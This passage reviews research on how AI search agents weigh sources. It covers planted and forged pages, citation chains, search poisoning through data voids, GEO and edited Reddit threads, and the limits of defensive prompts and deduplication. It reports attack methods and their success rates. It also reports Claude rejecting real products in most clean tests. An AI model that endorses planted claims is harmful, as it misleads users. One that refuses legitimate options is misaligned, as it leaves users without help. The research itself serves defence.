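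*SourceBench* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) ranked the systems in almost the reverse order of the first audit. It scored 3,996 sources from 12 systems on eight qualities, including relevance, accuracy, the standing of the domain and the clarity of the layout. GPT-5 came first and Perplexity's Sonar Pro tenth. GPT-5 also led on domain standing, with 4.7 out of 5 against Perplexity's 4.2, so layout and freshness don't explain the reversal. However, the two audits used different questions and may not have tested the same versions of the products.

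SourceBench's scores also rest on little human grading. A language model assigned them, guided by 45 pages that two graduate students had graded by hand. One author is affiliated with Gensee, whose search tool came third. That tool scored highest for relevance (4.4) but only middling for the standing of its domains (4.1), while GPT-5 scored much lower for relevance (3.9). A system can evidently be good at finding pages that match a query without being especially good at finding authoritative ones.

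The audits disagree too much to support a ranking of assistants, but they suggest that most, but not all, of the sources the assistants cite are respectable.

In September 2026, Amani and colleagues analysed donated conversations that included the full search results, which let them see the sources an assistant passed over as well as those it cited. Audits of citations cover only the cited sources. On ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, the cited pages tended to come from domains that were more popular, by Tranco ranking, than those in the search results as a whole. The researchers conclude that agents prefer "more authoritative" sources.

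Tranco can't support that conclusion, because it measures the traffic of whole domains. An anonymous Reddit thread, for example, is credited with all of Reddit's traffic. Popular sites may also have had more useful pages on the questions people asked, and the comparison doesn't account for that. The finding is better described as a preference for popular domains.

The finding by Amani and colleagues seems to conflict with the larger audit by Zhang and colleagues, in which most AI products cited less popular sites than Google did. The median domain had a Tranco rank of 746 for Google, about 3,800 for Gemini and about 3,900 for Copilot, though ChatGPT's was 713. But Zhang and colleagues compared assistants with ordinary search engines, while Amani and colleagues compared the pages an assistant cited with those it had received. Both results could hold if assistants' search tools return relatively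 obscure sites and the agents pick the better-known ones among them.

Even an agent that judges publishers perfectly can choose only from what its search returns. *Understanding AI Provider Recommendations in Local Service Markets* (2026) reports that web search improved an AI system's recommendations of nursing homes but had no discernible effect on its recommendations of doctors. For nursing homes, 35.8 per cent of the citations were to government sites, mostly the American government's comparison service. For doctors, the figure was 0.3 per cent, and the answers relied on hospital marketing and booking pages. The difference in sources could plausibly explain the difference in quality, but the evidence is only a correlation.

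### Crude cues rather than blindness

Changing only the publisher's name or web address on an item changes agents' choices, often by a lot. Agents judge publishers by cues such as a famous name, a type of institution or a large following. These cues often accompany reliability, which is why filtering by address improved answers, but they are a rough guide to whether a particular page is right.

An experiment by Song and colleagues suggests how a model might come to rely on publishers' names. They trained three small models to choose the better of two products, using invented shop names. In one version, one shop's name appeared on the better product in 80 per cent of the examples. The models then chose that shop's product 70 to 75 per cent of the time when both products were equally good. When the name appeared on the better product half the time, they showed no preference. A shop's record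 is a fair basis for guessing about a product nobody can inspect, but these models followed the name even though they could see that both products met the same requirements, much like an agent that counts a clinic's reputation twice. Commercial models may have learned their preferences in some other way, and nobody outside the companies can examine their training to find out.

Models also seem to use names to fill in missing information. When a request set a price limit and the results gave no prices, agents sometimes justified choosing a preferred shop by saying it was usually cheap. Missing information explains only part of the preference, however. Adding the same suitable price to both products cut the preferred shop's share by 28 points for Tulu 3 8B, but by only 3 points for Qwen3.5-27B, which still chose that shop over 90 per cent of the time.

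Models respond better to a reason for choosing something than to a request to disregard what they already associate with a name. When Song and colleagues told five models that the address had no bearing on the price, the preferred shop's share changed by no more than 1.3 percentage points. When they instead told the models that the other shop was usually cheap, the share fell by 7 to 23 points. Khan and colleagues found that telling models not to favour any outlet failed, but when they told GPT-4.1 Nano to prioritise price among sellers on Amazon, its choice of the cheapest offer rose from 48 to 70 per cent.

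Giving agents more information about publishers may therefore not help much. They already have the web address and act on it, and a follower count or a well-known brand could make matters worse by adding another crude cue. The publisher's record on the subject would be more useful, along with some assurance that the page really comes from that publisher. Without that assurance, an agent that trusts government agencies will also trust a forged page that carries an agency's name.

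## How agents count repeated and coordinated sources

A forged publisher's name makes a single page look more reliable than it is. Someone can also publish the same false claim on several pages, so that several sources seem to support it. Agreement between sources is a good reason to believe a claim only if they didn't all get it from the same place.

### What agreement is worth

Suppose an agent gives a claim a 20 per cent chance of being true, or odds of 0.25. It then reads a report that is three times as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false. By Bayes' rule, the odds triple to 0.75, a probability of 43 per cent. If two more reports reach the same conclusion independently, each triples the odds again:

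0.25 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 6.75

That is a probability of 87 per cent. But if the other two reports are copies of the first, they would appear whether or not the claim was true, so each multiplies the odds by 1:

0.25 × 3 × 1 × 1 = 0.75

If a claim has a 20 per cent probability of being true and one report triples its odds, the probability rises to 43 per cent. It should stay there when other pages only copy that report. An agent that triples the odds for every page it finds will trust a rumour and two copies of it as much as three separate investigations. Weighting pages by their publishers' reliability doesn't fix this, because each copy still adds weight.

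Agents can also make the opposite mistake and treat a new observation as a repeat of an old one, which *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) points out can discard evidence. An agent that dismisses three independent reports as copies stays at 43 per cent confidence when it should reach 87.

Many real cases fall in between. Three newspapers might start from the same press release, and each might then call a different expert. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, cite a standard formula for such cases. If the errors in the reports are normally distributed with equal variance, and the correlation between any two errors is ρ, then *k* reports are worth

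n = k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

independent ones. With ρ at 0.5, three reports that agree are worth 1.5 independent reports. The odds become 0.25 × 3^1.5, or about 1.3, and the probability is 57 per cent. Further reports add less and less, because *n* can never exceed 1/ρ. In this example the limit is two independent reports, so even a thousand articles based on the press release couldn't raise the probability above 69 per cent.

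To use this formula, an agent has to know how the reports are related, which their text may not show. In *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, Bara (2026) describes three analysts who predict that a firm will default. One has studied its accounts, another has seen payment data from its banks, and a third has interviewed its suppliers. Three other analysts make the same prediction with different arguments, but all rely on one credit-rating report. The first group provides much more evidence, although both groups might write the same words. Bara proves that no method that uses only the reports can always tell such cases apart.

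The agent would need to know which evidence each report came from and how much each report added to it. A record of origins supplies only the first. It might show that three articles used the same press release, but it wouldn't show whether any of the reporters checked it.

Bara also measured the harm from ignoring shared origins. A language model extracted estimates from invented documents, and a formula that treated the estimates as independent combined them into a range of likely values. The range contained the true value 94 per cent of the time with one report on a document, but only 26 per cent of the time with 32 reports on the same document, because each additional report narrowed the range without adding much evidence.

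Copying is common even when nobody intends to mislead. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) searched 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019 for text that also appeared at another outlet. It found a near-copy for 18.9 per cent of the articles, and the true share is probably higher because many possible matches were outside the sample. Of the 150 matched pairs it classified, 52 were news-agency stories, 40 came from outlets with the same owner, 22 were syndicated and eight were press releases. Most of the rest were false matches caused by standard text such as login pages.

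### Repetition against a better source

Schuster and colleagues tested whether repetition could overcome the preference for government sources that their 13 models had shown. They gave each model a table of facts from a government agency and a conflicting table from a social media account. They then made the social media table appear to have more support and measured how much the models' preferences changed.

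| Support for the social media version | Average change in source preference (points) |
|---|---|
| Identical tables from two accounts | 33.9 |
| The same table twice from one account | 30.0 |
| One table that names two accounts | 6.2 |

The models responded mainly to repeated text, not to the number of sources. Every model came to prefer the social media version whenever a table appeared twice, but the models kept their preference for the government source when two accounts shared a single table. A model that counted sources would have treated two accounts the same way in both layouts and ignored a second copy from the same account.

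Models usually preferred a table with no source over a sourced one when the unsourced table was repeated. Schuster and colleagues compare this to the illusory truth effect, in which people rate a statement as more accurate because they have seen it before. Telling the models to judge the sources' credibility and ignore simple repetition weakened this preference, but only the largest Llama model returned to its original ranking of sources.

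The researchers then trained the effect out of one small model, Gemma 3 4B, by a method called distillation, in which a new version of a model learns to imitate an existing one. The original model, *T*, saw each pair of tables once. The new version, *S*, saw the same pair both with and without a repeated table. Training minimised

0.2 × KL(T without repetition ‖ S without repetition) + 0.8 × KL(T without repetition ‖ S with repetition)

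KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two sets of answer probabilities differ. The first term preserves the model's existing preferences, and the second penalises the model for changing its answer when a table appears twice.

Training used newspapers and individuals as sources, while the test used government agencies and social media accounts. When an unsourced table competed with a government one, the effect of repetition fell by 79.2 per cent, from 45.9 to 9.55 points. The trained version kept 72.5 per cent of the original preference for the government source. It was also prompted to consider credibility, so these results can't be attributed to training alone.

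This result is promising for exact copies, but the model learned to answer as if the second table weren't there. Its training didn't teach it to distinguish a copy from a matching independent report. If it treated real corroboration the same way, it would discard useful evidence.

### Several planted pages in one search

An agent on the web is more likely to find several pages that agree than to find the same table twice. Chen, Ren and colleagues tested how agents respond to such pages in the SearchGEO experiment of June 2026. Each of the 13 models answered 44 requests for recommendations. It answered each request seven times, once with clean search results and six times with planted content, for a total of 308 cases per model.

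Three of the six conditions planted hidden instructions, hidden claims, or a snippet that promoted a product its page never mentioned. These rarely worked, with average success rates of 0.3, 2.4 and 1.2 per cent respectively. The other three conditions imitated signs of reliability. One used a forged institutional page, and another used three pages of different types that agreed without citing one another. The third used a citation chain, in which a review cited a forged authority and a forum post cited both.

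The table shows the percentage of cases in which the agent endorsed the planted claim. A recommendation counted even if the agent hedged it.

| Model | All six types | Forged institution | Three agreeing pages | Citation chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 31.4 | 27.3 | 72.7 | 65.9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 25.8 | 25.0 | 45.5 | 75.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.2 | 18.2 | 52.3 | 50.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 20.1 | 22.7 | 34.1 | 61.4 |
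| MiniMax M2.7 | 17.4 | 25.0 | 29.5 | 45.5 |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 14.4 | 13.6 | 29.5 | 40.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.5 | 18.2 | 27.3 | 29.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9.1 | 11.4 | 9.1 | 31.8 |
| Grok 4.3 | 7.6 | 6.8 | 9.1 | 29.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 7.2 | 9.1 | 2.3 | 29.5 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 6.4 | 6.8 | 9.1 | 22.7 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.8 | 0.0 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Average | 13.4 | 14.2 | 24.8 | 37.2 |

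Nine of the 13 models endorsed the claim more often when they saw a citation chain than when they saw three pages that didn't cite one another. This is the most worrying result, because a chain's later pages openly rely on the first, so it should persuade less than the same number of independent pages. Chen, Ren and colleagues suggest that most models endorse an unfamiliar product only when they see an authority as well as agreement, and the chain supplied both. The experiment can't separate the effect of the forged authority from that of the citations.

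The success rate of three agreeing pages also varied by subject, from 8.4 per cent in health cases and 10.5 per cent in finance cases to 38.5 per cent in consumer technology cases and 42.0 per cent in legal ones.

Planted pages sometimes influenced answers that did not endorse their claims. GPT-5.4-mini scored how far each answer had moved from a reference answer towards the planted claim, on a scale from 0 to 1. In 15 per cent of cases where a citation chain did not win an endorsement, the answer still moved at least 0.3 further towards the claim than the same model's answer to clean results. Even Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers moved that far in eight of 264 cases.

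Asking an agent to review its own answer may not reveal the problem. On consumer technology questions where the planted content had succeeded, models rated the credibility of their own answers at 0.61 on average. GPT-5.4-mini rated the same answers at 0.30 without being told about the planted content.

These rates apply only when the planted pages have already reached the search results, so they don't show how often such attacks would succeed on the live web. GPT-5.4-mini was both a judge and one of the models tested, but favouritism is unlikely because Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with all of its judgements in a sample of the cases where GPT-5.4-mini judged itself.

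### Distinct pages and copies

Chen, Ren and colleagues varied the number of planted pages for Gemini 3 Flash. The success rate rose from 39 per cent with one page to 55 per cent with two distinct pages that agreed and 77 per cent with three. Extra copies of a single forged institutional page made almost no difference.

The position of the planted pages in the search results had no significant effect on their success. Three agreeing pages succeeded in 77.3 per cent of cases at the top of the results, 63.6 per cent in the middle and 76.7 per cent at the bottom (p = .27). For citation chains, the figures were 69.0, 64.3 and 65.1 per cent (p = .89). About 44 cases at each position are too few to reliably detect a ten-point difference, so rank may still have a modest effect.

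Differences in models and tasks may explain why the finding on copies seems to contradict the one by Schuster and colleagues. Schuster and colleagues tested older open models, which had to choose between two equally plausible answers without reasoning. The researchers measured changes in probability, so they could detect even a small effect of repetition. Gemini 3 Flash could search again, received real pages alongside the planted ones, and was counted as misled only if its final answer recommended the product. A second copy might have made the claim seem more likely without changing the recommendation.

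The choice of model probably explains part of the difference. Metales and colleagues showed four models reports from invented outlets, then asked them whether claims about invented people were true. The table shows the percentage of 80 false claims that each model accepted.

| Reports shown | Llama 3.2 3B | phi4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One report | 6 | 21 | 93 | 64 |
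| Three copies from one outlet | 0 | 62 | 100 | 61 |
| Three copies from three outlets | 71 | 90 | 100 | 76 |
| Three different wordings | 34 | 97 | 100 | 100 |

Phi4 behaved much like the models Schuster and colleagues tested. Copies from a single outlet raised its acceptance rate from 21 to 62 per cent. Llama ignored copies from one outlet but accepted most claims when the same text came from three. Gemini 2.5 Pro behaved more like Gemini 3 Flash did in the SearchGEO experiment. Copies had no significant effect on it, but it accepted every claim that appeared in three different wordings. Gemini 2.5 Flash usually accepted the first report, so copies could raise its acceptance rate only slightly.

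Different wording is weak evidence that reporters worked separately, so Gemini 2.5 Pro's response had some basis. But a language model can easily reword a story. Bara found that a program for grouping duplicate reports made the same kind of mistake. The number of groups it found changed by 1.4 on average when the reports were made to look more or less similar, but by only 0.04 when the number of true sources changed fourfold.

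### Telling an agent that sources are related

An agent that can't work out where reports came from might still be told, and *What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026) tests whether models use such information. Its scenarios contain conflicting reports and describe each source's past accuracy and whether the reports rest on separate evidence. Changing whether the evidence was independent moved GPT-5.4's choices by 70.2 percentage points and Claude Opus 4.7's by 55.0, but GPT-6 Sol's by only 0.7.

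GPT-6 Sol relied on past accuracy instead. Swapping the sources' histories changed its choices by 100 points. Past accuracy is worth considering, but a model that follows it so completely will overlook the difference between one observation and several. Qwen3.8-27B identified the more accurate source 99.5 per cent of the time but didn't use that information, as swapping the histories had no effect on its choices.

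A warning can also make a model reject too many claims. When Metales and colleagues told Gemini 2.5 Pro that three copies were reprints of one story, it accepted none of the false claims, down from 76 per cent. But it had accepted 64 per cent after a single report with no warning, and three reprints should count for at least as much as one report. It also rejected every true claim about invented people that came with the warning. The warning made no significant difference to Llama or phi4.

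Another option is to tell the agent to count each source once. Shao and colleagues gave four models this instruction and six reports from two sources. Each report had a 65 per cent chance of being right, and the prompt explained how closely reports from the same source were related, so the researchers could calculate the correct answer exactly.

In all 744 cases where the six reports had independent errors, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction to count each source once. Both models had been almost exactly right without the instruction, but it made them ignore four useful reports and raised their mean squared error by 0.044, which corresponds to a typical error of about 21 percentage points. For Claude Haiku 5.5, the instruction increased the error when the reports were independent and reduced it by a similar amount when they were copies. Counting each source once is therefore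 safe only when the extra reports add no information.

### Defensive prompts and setups

In the SearchGEO experiment, Chen, Ren and colleagues tested a broader defensive prompt on three models. The prompt contained instructions to rank sources by quality, check that domains were genuine, watch for hidden instructions, and find two or three independent sources before accepting a claim. They also ran the models in the OpenClaw assistant's standard setup, with small changes to make the results comparable. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

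| Model | No defence | Defensive prompt | OpenClaw setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 31.4 | 24.6 | 34.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 20.1 | 12.9 | 12.9 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 17.4 | 6.1 | 13.6 |

The prompt helped all three models, but not against every kind of planted content. For MiniMax M2.7, it cut the success rate of attacks using three agreeing pages from 29.5 to 6.8 per cent. For Gemini 3 Flash, the success rate of the same attack fell only from 72.7 to 54.5 per cent, while that of citation chains rose from 65.9 to 68.2 per cent, a difference of one case. The prompt's request for two or three independent sources may be part of the problem, because three planted pages appear to satisfy it.

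The OpenClaw setup protected two of the models but made Gemini 3 Flash more likely to trust a forged institution, raising the forgery's success rate from 27.3 to 59.1 per cent. The researchers didn't identify which part of the setup was responsible. A developer therefore can't assume that a defence tested on one model will work on another.

Adding more reviewer agents doesn't solve the problem if they all read the same pages. In *TriShieldRAG* (2026), three models from different companies received documents that all supported false answers. The models' agreement score was 0.96, and they were wrong 99 per cent of the time. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) reports that agents sharing a feed accepted rumours more than half the time, whether they decided by majority vote or left the decision to a judge with access to the original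 material.

### Removing copies before the agent reads them

Software can also remove copies before the agent sees them. Metales and colleagues simulated a stream of news in which each false claim had one original report and ten copies. Showing the judging model only one report from each group of copies cut the share of false claims it accepted by 10 to 24 percentage points, depending on the model. The share of true claims it accepted fell by at most 4.2 points.

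This worked better than counting the groups. The researchers' software recognised 92 per cent of lightly edited copies, but one missed copy is enough to look like a second source. The chance of missing at least one of ten is

1 − 0.92¹⁰ = 0.57

A rule that accepted any claim with two apparent sources let through 57 per cent of the copied falsehoods, and anyone could raise a falsehood's chance of being accepted by publishing more copies of it.

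This software recognised none of the 200 articles that phi4 had reworded. A second method, which checks whether a later report contains new names, dates or figures, caught 91 per cent of those rewrites and wrongly flagged one of 100 independent reports. But it caught 17 per cent of the stories that journalists had based on a shared source, because journalists usually add their own details.

Neither method works when people agree on a false claim and then write about it separately, because their pages contain no copied text to find. The three agreeing pages in the SearchGEO experiment were of this kind, so removing duplicates would probably have left them in place.

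### When distrust goes too far

An agent could avoid all these errors by rejecting unfamiliar sources, but it would then reject true claims as well. In the SearchGEO test of OpenClaw skills, Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected all ten invented skills that GPT-5.4-mini accepted, but it also rejected the real product in eight of ten clean cases. It gave no useful answer in any of the ten clean cases, whereas GPT-5.4-mini answered all of them reasonably.

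Chen, Ren and colleagues repeated the attack with skills for OpenClaw and two other agent systems, using six tasks for each. GPT-5.4-mini accepted the invented skill in 17 of 18 cases, the larger GPT-5.5 in 16, and Claude in none. Claude's excessive suspicion did not extend to three clean tests of Hermes Agent, one of the other two systems, or to eight tests of ordinary developer tools, where it never wrongly rejected the real product.

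The stakes of the task also seemed to matter. The researchers rewrote four of the OpenClaw tasks so that the skill would only read information, for example by summarising flight prices instead of booking a flight. Claude no longer called the real product fake or unsafe, but it still failed to give a useful answer in three of the four.

Claude rejected OpenClaw even when nobody had tampered with the search results, so it wasn't just detecting planted pages. Caution makes sense before installing software that can spend money or read private messages, but an attack success rate can't show whether an agent wrongly rejects good products, because an agent that rejects everything scores zero. The main SearchGEO experiment included clean searches, but the researchers used them to check that no model endorsed the planted products unprompted. They didn't measure how often a model rejected a good product,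 so Claude's score of 0.0 per cent shows that it resisted the planted claims, but not that it could tell good sources from bad ones.

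## How planted pages reach the answers of deployed assistants

The SearchGEO experiment put false pages directly into an agent's search results. On the live web, people who plant a page have to get it there themselves. Search poisoning means publishing or altering pages so that a search system returns them and an answer repeats their false claims. It takes three steps. The search system has to index the page, it has to retrieve the page for someone's question, and the agent has to endorse the claim. The attempt fails if any step fails, so the overall chance is a product:

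P(endorsed) = P(indexed) × P(retrieved given indexed) × P(endorsed given retrieved)

Suppose a false page about a digestive supplement has an 80 per cent chance of entering the index. Once there, it comes up for 25 per cent of questions on the subject, and the agent endorses its claim in 40 per cent of those cases:

0.8 × 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.08

On average, 8 per cent of answers will be false. But the first step succeeds or fails for everyone at once, so if 1,000 people ask, the likely result is either about 100 false answers or none.

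Most published success rates cover only some of the factors in this product, and those from SearchGEO and the Synthetic Web benchmark cover only the last. A high rank helps a planted page mainly at the second step, because an agent receives only the first few results. A lack of competing pages helps at the second step and also at the third, because nothing contradicts the planted claim. The agent's misplaced trust also helps the planted page at the third step.

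### From web spam to GEO

Early web spam pages had to outrank other pages to be seen. Site owners filled pages with popular search words and, once search engines began to count links, some bought or traded links. Researchers designed TrustRank as a defence.

In the late 2010s, Michael Golebiewski of Microsoft and the researcher danah boyd described data voids, which are searches for which little or no reliable content exists, so a page can rank first with little or no competition. *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (Guerra, Jobe and colleagues, 2026) summarises the five kinds they identified. Breaking news creates a void for a few hours or days. After the 2017 shooting in Sutherland Springs, Texas, pages blaming left-wing groups appeared before any official information did. Someone can also coin a new term and publish the only pages that use it, or take over an outdated term that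 people still search for but reputable writers have dropped. Fragmented concepts are different phrasings of one subject that bring up different sets of pages. Problematic queries, such as "did the Holocaust happen?", use wording that few reliable pages address.

Generative engine optimization (GEO) means editing web content so that AI answers cite or recommend it. Emerging Europe's *Prompt and circumstance* traces the name to a paper that Pranjal Aggarwal and colleagues posted in November 2023. The paper tested nine tactics, one of which, adding citations, increased the presence of fifth-ranked pages in answers by up to 115 per cent. Much GEO is honest marketing, but the same tactics can promote a page that makes false claims.

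PoisonedRAG showed that a few malicious texts in a document collection could make a retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) system give an attacker's chosen answers to particular questions. Nestaas and colleagues showed that text on a page could shift a model's choice towards particular products or sources. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) point out that attacks on RAG usually assume the attacker can write to the collection, and that research on generative engine optimization (GEO) largely assumes the search system has already retrieved the page. Such work therefore tends to leave out the problem of getting a page retrieved, which is hard enough to support a search optimization industry worth more than $80 billion a year.

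### Questions with only one answer on the web

In February 2026, the BBC journalist Thomas Germain tested whether AI assistants would repeat a false claim he had planted online. He explains in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* that the test needed only one article, on a personal website with little traffic. The article, "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs", reported the results of an invented contest in South Dakota. ChatGPT and Google's AI repeated the claim, but Anthropic's Claude did not.

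The planted page reached the assistants' answers mainly because no other pages competed with it. Gizmodo's *You Can 'Hack' ChatGPT to Become the World's Best Anything* notes that Google's data shows a flat line for searches on the topic, which made it easy to dominate. A high rank is little evidence of authority when a page has no competition. The assistants that repeated the claim also misplaced their trust, since Germain was the only source for his own talent. Claude may have doubted the page or never retrieved it, and its answer doesn't show which.

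In a study published in October 2026, Guerra and colleagues ran a controlled version of this test. They invented 56 harmless false stories covering the five kinds of data void and published one page for each story. One page claimed that small aircraft at the 2026 Singapore Airshow were always red. They then asked ChatGPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about each story in a neutral, an excited and a sceptical tone, and collected 504 answers.

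The planted page appeared in 31 per cent of the answers. This figure overstates how often the assistants endorsed the page, because it includes answers that only listed the page's address or warned the user about it. In 109 answers, or 22 per cent, the assistant used or cited the page without any warning, which is probably closer to the true rate.

The choice of website made the largest difference. Pages on a site more than six years old, with links from other sites, appeared in 56 per cent of answers. Pages on new sites that the researchers had brought to Google's attention appeared in 29 per cent. Google indexed both groups within two days, so the gap must have arisen after indexing. A third group of pages, on new sites that search engines had to discover for themselves, appeared in none of 135 answers, probably because the search engines never indexed them.

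An established site helped much more with some assistants than others. Gemini's rates were 78 per cent for the old site and 14 per cent for the new ones that Google had indexed, while ChatGPT's were 38 and 43 per cent. The old site differed from the new ones in age, links and reputation, so the experiment can't show whether it helped by raising the page's rank or by making the assistant trust the page.

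GEO features, such as statistics and an opening summary, had no detectable effect. Only ten pages lacked them, so the study could have missed a small effect, but Guerra and colleagues could rule out a doubling of the odds of success. This makes sense in a data void, where a page has few competitors. Planted pages were most likely to succeed on breaking news queries and least likely on problematic queries, perhaps because a loaded question makes a model more cautious.

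The tone of a user's question had no significant overall effect on how often the planted page appeared in answers. It appeared in 28 per cent of answers to sceptical questions and 34 per cent of answers to excited ones. When assistants used or cited the page, they added a warning more often if the question was sceptical (41 per cent of answers) than if it was neutral (16 per cent).

### When other pages compete

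In April 2026, Liu, Hong and colleagues at Fudan University in China published 27 articles on three topics, on sites that assistants often cited, and questioned ten assistants every day for a week (*From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, 2026). Each article contained invented details, so the researchers could recognise its influence even when an answer gave no citation. Southern reported on 19 October that four English-language tools had picked up a made-up concept within a week, while other topics were mostly not picked up (*AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds*, 2026).

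| Topic | Assistants that cited an article (of 10) | Answers citing an article (%) | Answers repeating an invented detail (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented concept | 8 | 62.9 | 32.2 |
| Opinion on an existing subject | 3 | 18.8 | 3.5 |
| Invented product | 3 | 36.4 | 4.7 |

The percentages overstate how often assistants used the articles, because they exclude assistants that never cited an article on a given topic and count the others only from the day they first did. Of all 1,004 answers that week, 17.5 per cent cited an article and 7.5 per cent repeated an invented detail.

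The assistants also sometimes cited the articles without repeating their invented details. After Perplexity first cited the invented concept, it cited the articles in 37 per cent of its answers but never repeated an invented detail. Grok cited them in 94 per cent and repeated an invented detail in 53 per cent.

Planted articles can succeed on ordinary topics too. Liu and colleagues repeated the test with ten more invented topics, including products, places and food, and for nine of them, at least one answer cited a planted article or repeated a detail from one. Of 2,100 answers, 32.4 per cent cited a planted article and 28.8 per cent repeated a detail.

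The original product may have done badly because the researchers asked which product suited a need and whether to buy it, and such questions have many real answers. People had already written at length about the subject of the opinion. The articles about the product and the opinion therefore had competition, unlike those about the invented concept. Liu and colleagues favour this sort of explanation but caution that novelty, competition and the kind of question varied together.

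The site mattered here too. The researchers wrote five pairs of matching articles about obscure places and put one of each pair on a site that assistants often cite. That article showed up first in all five cases. Among the rarely cited sites, the most successful needed 20 articles before any assistant responded, and 40 articles on a self-hosted blog drew no citations within a week. Germain's success with a personal website is therefore a poor guide to what a new blog can achieve.

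How often an assistant cites a site is weak evidence of who wrote a given page there. Of 22 publishing platforms tied to often-cited domains, 15 had low or medium barriers both to opening an account and to posting. An agent that judges a page by its web address will trust a stranger's post as much as it trusts the whole site. The planted articles in this experiment probably reached answers through both a lack of competing pages and misplaced trust in the host site. The researchers didn't record where the articles ranked, so the host site may have helped partly by raising their rank.

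A search index can keep a false page after its author deletes it. Liu and colleagues deleted all 27 articles after 11 days, but several assistants still cited some of them during the remaining four days of the test.

Companies also sell this kind of publicity. The researchers paid a GEO company $14 to promote an invented research method, and the company published 13 posts in under half an hour. Within another hour, the Chinese assistant Doubao cited one of them and repeated its invented details. This single purchase, for an invented subject, shows that the service exists and can work, but not how often it does.

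Sometimes a planted page's own text gives an agent good reason to doubt it. Smithsonian magazine describes a project in which researchers invented a disease and planted it in bogus scientific preprints, which are papers posted before peer review. The researchers put obvious signs of the hoax in the papers, but chatbots presented the disease as real and some scientists cited the preprints. No other page could have described the invented disease, but misplaced trust in the preprint format seems to have mattered more, since anyone who read the papers properly should have noticed the hoax.

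### Text added to pages that agents already use

Anyone can poison search results without creating a new page, by commenting on a Reddit thread or editing a Wikipedia article that search systems already return. Such a page has already passed the first step and often passes the second, but the search engine still has to index the new text and moderators have to leave it in place.

In a study of this route released in May 2026, Zhang and colleagues at Cornell Tech put 11 groups of related questions, 176 in total, to three open-source research agents, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink, all of which used GPT-4o-mini. Between 16.7 and 23.4 per cent of the pages the agents retrieved came from eight platforms where the public can post. Reddit supplied more than half of those pages for every agent.

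The same pages kept coming back. The researchers measured a page's recurrence within a group of questions as

recurrence = questions for which the agent retrieved the page / questions in the group

OmniThink retrieved the same YouTube video for 11 differently worded questions comparing products. For each agent, at least 10 of the 11 question groups had a publicly editable page that came up for two or more questions. Someone who wants to influence the answers therefore doesn't need to guess how a user will phrase a question or what the agent will search for. This opportunity varies by subject. STORM retrieved 48 recurring pages for questions about cancelling a Comcast internet or television service but only one for questions about weight-loss supplements, where health authorities may supply more of the results.

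On the same questions, 12.1 per cent of the citations from Google's Gemini Deep Research were to the public platforms, compared with 0.4 per cent for OpenAI Deep Research. Commercial research agents show only the pages they cite, so OpenAI's agent may have retrieved more pages from these platforms than it cited.

The researchers then simulated an attack without posting anything online. For each group of questions, they chose the publicly editable page that the agent had retrieved most often. Whenever a search returned that page, software added to its snippet about 13 words praising an invented product or service. In one case, the added text recommended a fictitious restaurant called Sol Azteca, and Co-STORM's report on Mexican food near Austin described it as "highly recommended".

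| Agent | Received the added text (%) | Named the invented item, if received (%) | Named it overall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6 | 50.6 | 30.7 |
| STORM | 76.2 | 48.6 | 37.1 |
| OmniThink | 57.4 | 37.8 | 21.7 |

The last column is the product of the other two, apart from rounding. It covers the second and third steps of search poisoning, assuming the first has succeeded. The paper's abstract gives 38 to 51 per cent as the share of reports that cited the added text, but in the results that range appears in the middle column.

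Some of the assumptions favoured the attacker. The researchers could see which pages the agents retrieved, while an outsider would have to estimate this from ordinary searches. The added words also always appeared in the snippet, but a search engine might choose a different passage. In a second test, the researchers targeted three pages per group and gave the agents whole Reddit threads with a longer recommendation at the end. The added text made up less than 4 per cent of what the agents retrieved, but the agents that received it named the invented item in 30 to 53 per cent of reports.

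These figures count any report that named the item, even if the report did not endorse it. GPT-4o-mini is also a small, old model, and newer ones may be harder to mislead.

The researchers chose pages for how often they came up, not for how high they ranked. The agents had other pages to draw on, since Austin has plenty of real Mexican restaurants. The main weakness was misplaced trust. None of the three agents checked each contribution to a page separately, so they treated a stranger's sentence as part of an established thread.

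The effect of the added text varied with the subject. Agents that received it named an invented roadside assistance service in 45 to 100 per cent of reports but an invented cryptocurrency in 0 to 30 per cent. Zhang and colleagues suspect that models are more sceptical of unknown cryptocurrencies.

Detecting the added text proved difficult. Some filters remove passages to which a language model assigns low probability, which works against garbled text. But the added recommendations read more smoothly than ordinary posts, so such a filter would tend to remove the genuine posts instead. Blocking all eight public platforms would stop the attack on those platforms but would also remove genuine advice. In a test with Co-STORM, blocking lowered the average quality score only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5, although the researchers doubt that this score measures what users would lose.

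After an early version of the study appeared, moderators of a Reddit forum on medical supplements said people were already targeting the forum this way, and the moderators changed their practices. The researchers then simulated an attack using 460 questions about supplements. Co-STORM received the added text for 21.5 per cent of the questions and named a nonexistent compound in 10 per cent of its reports.

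### Fake shops and support numbers

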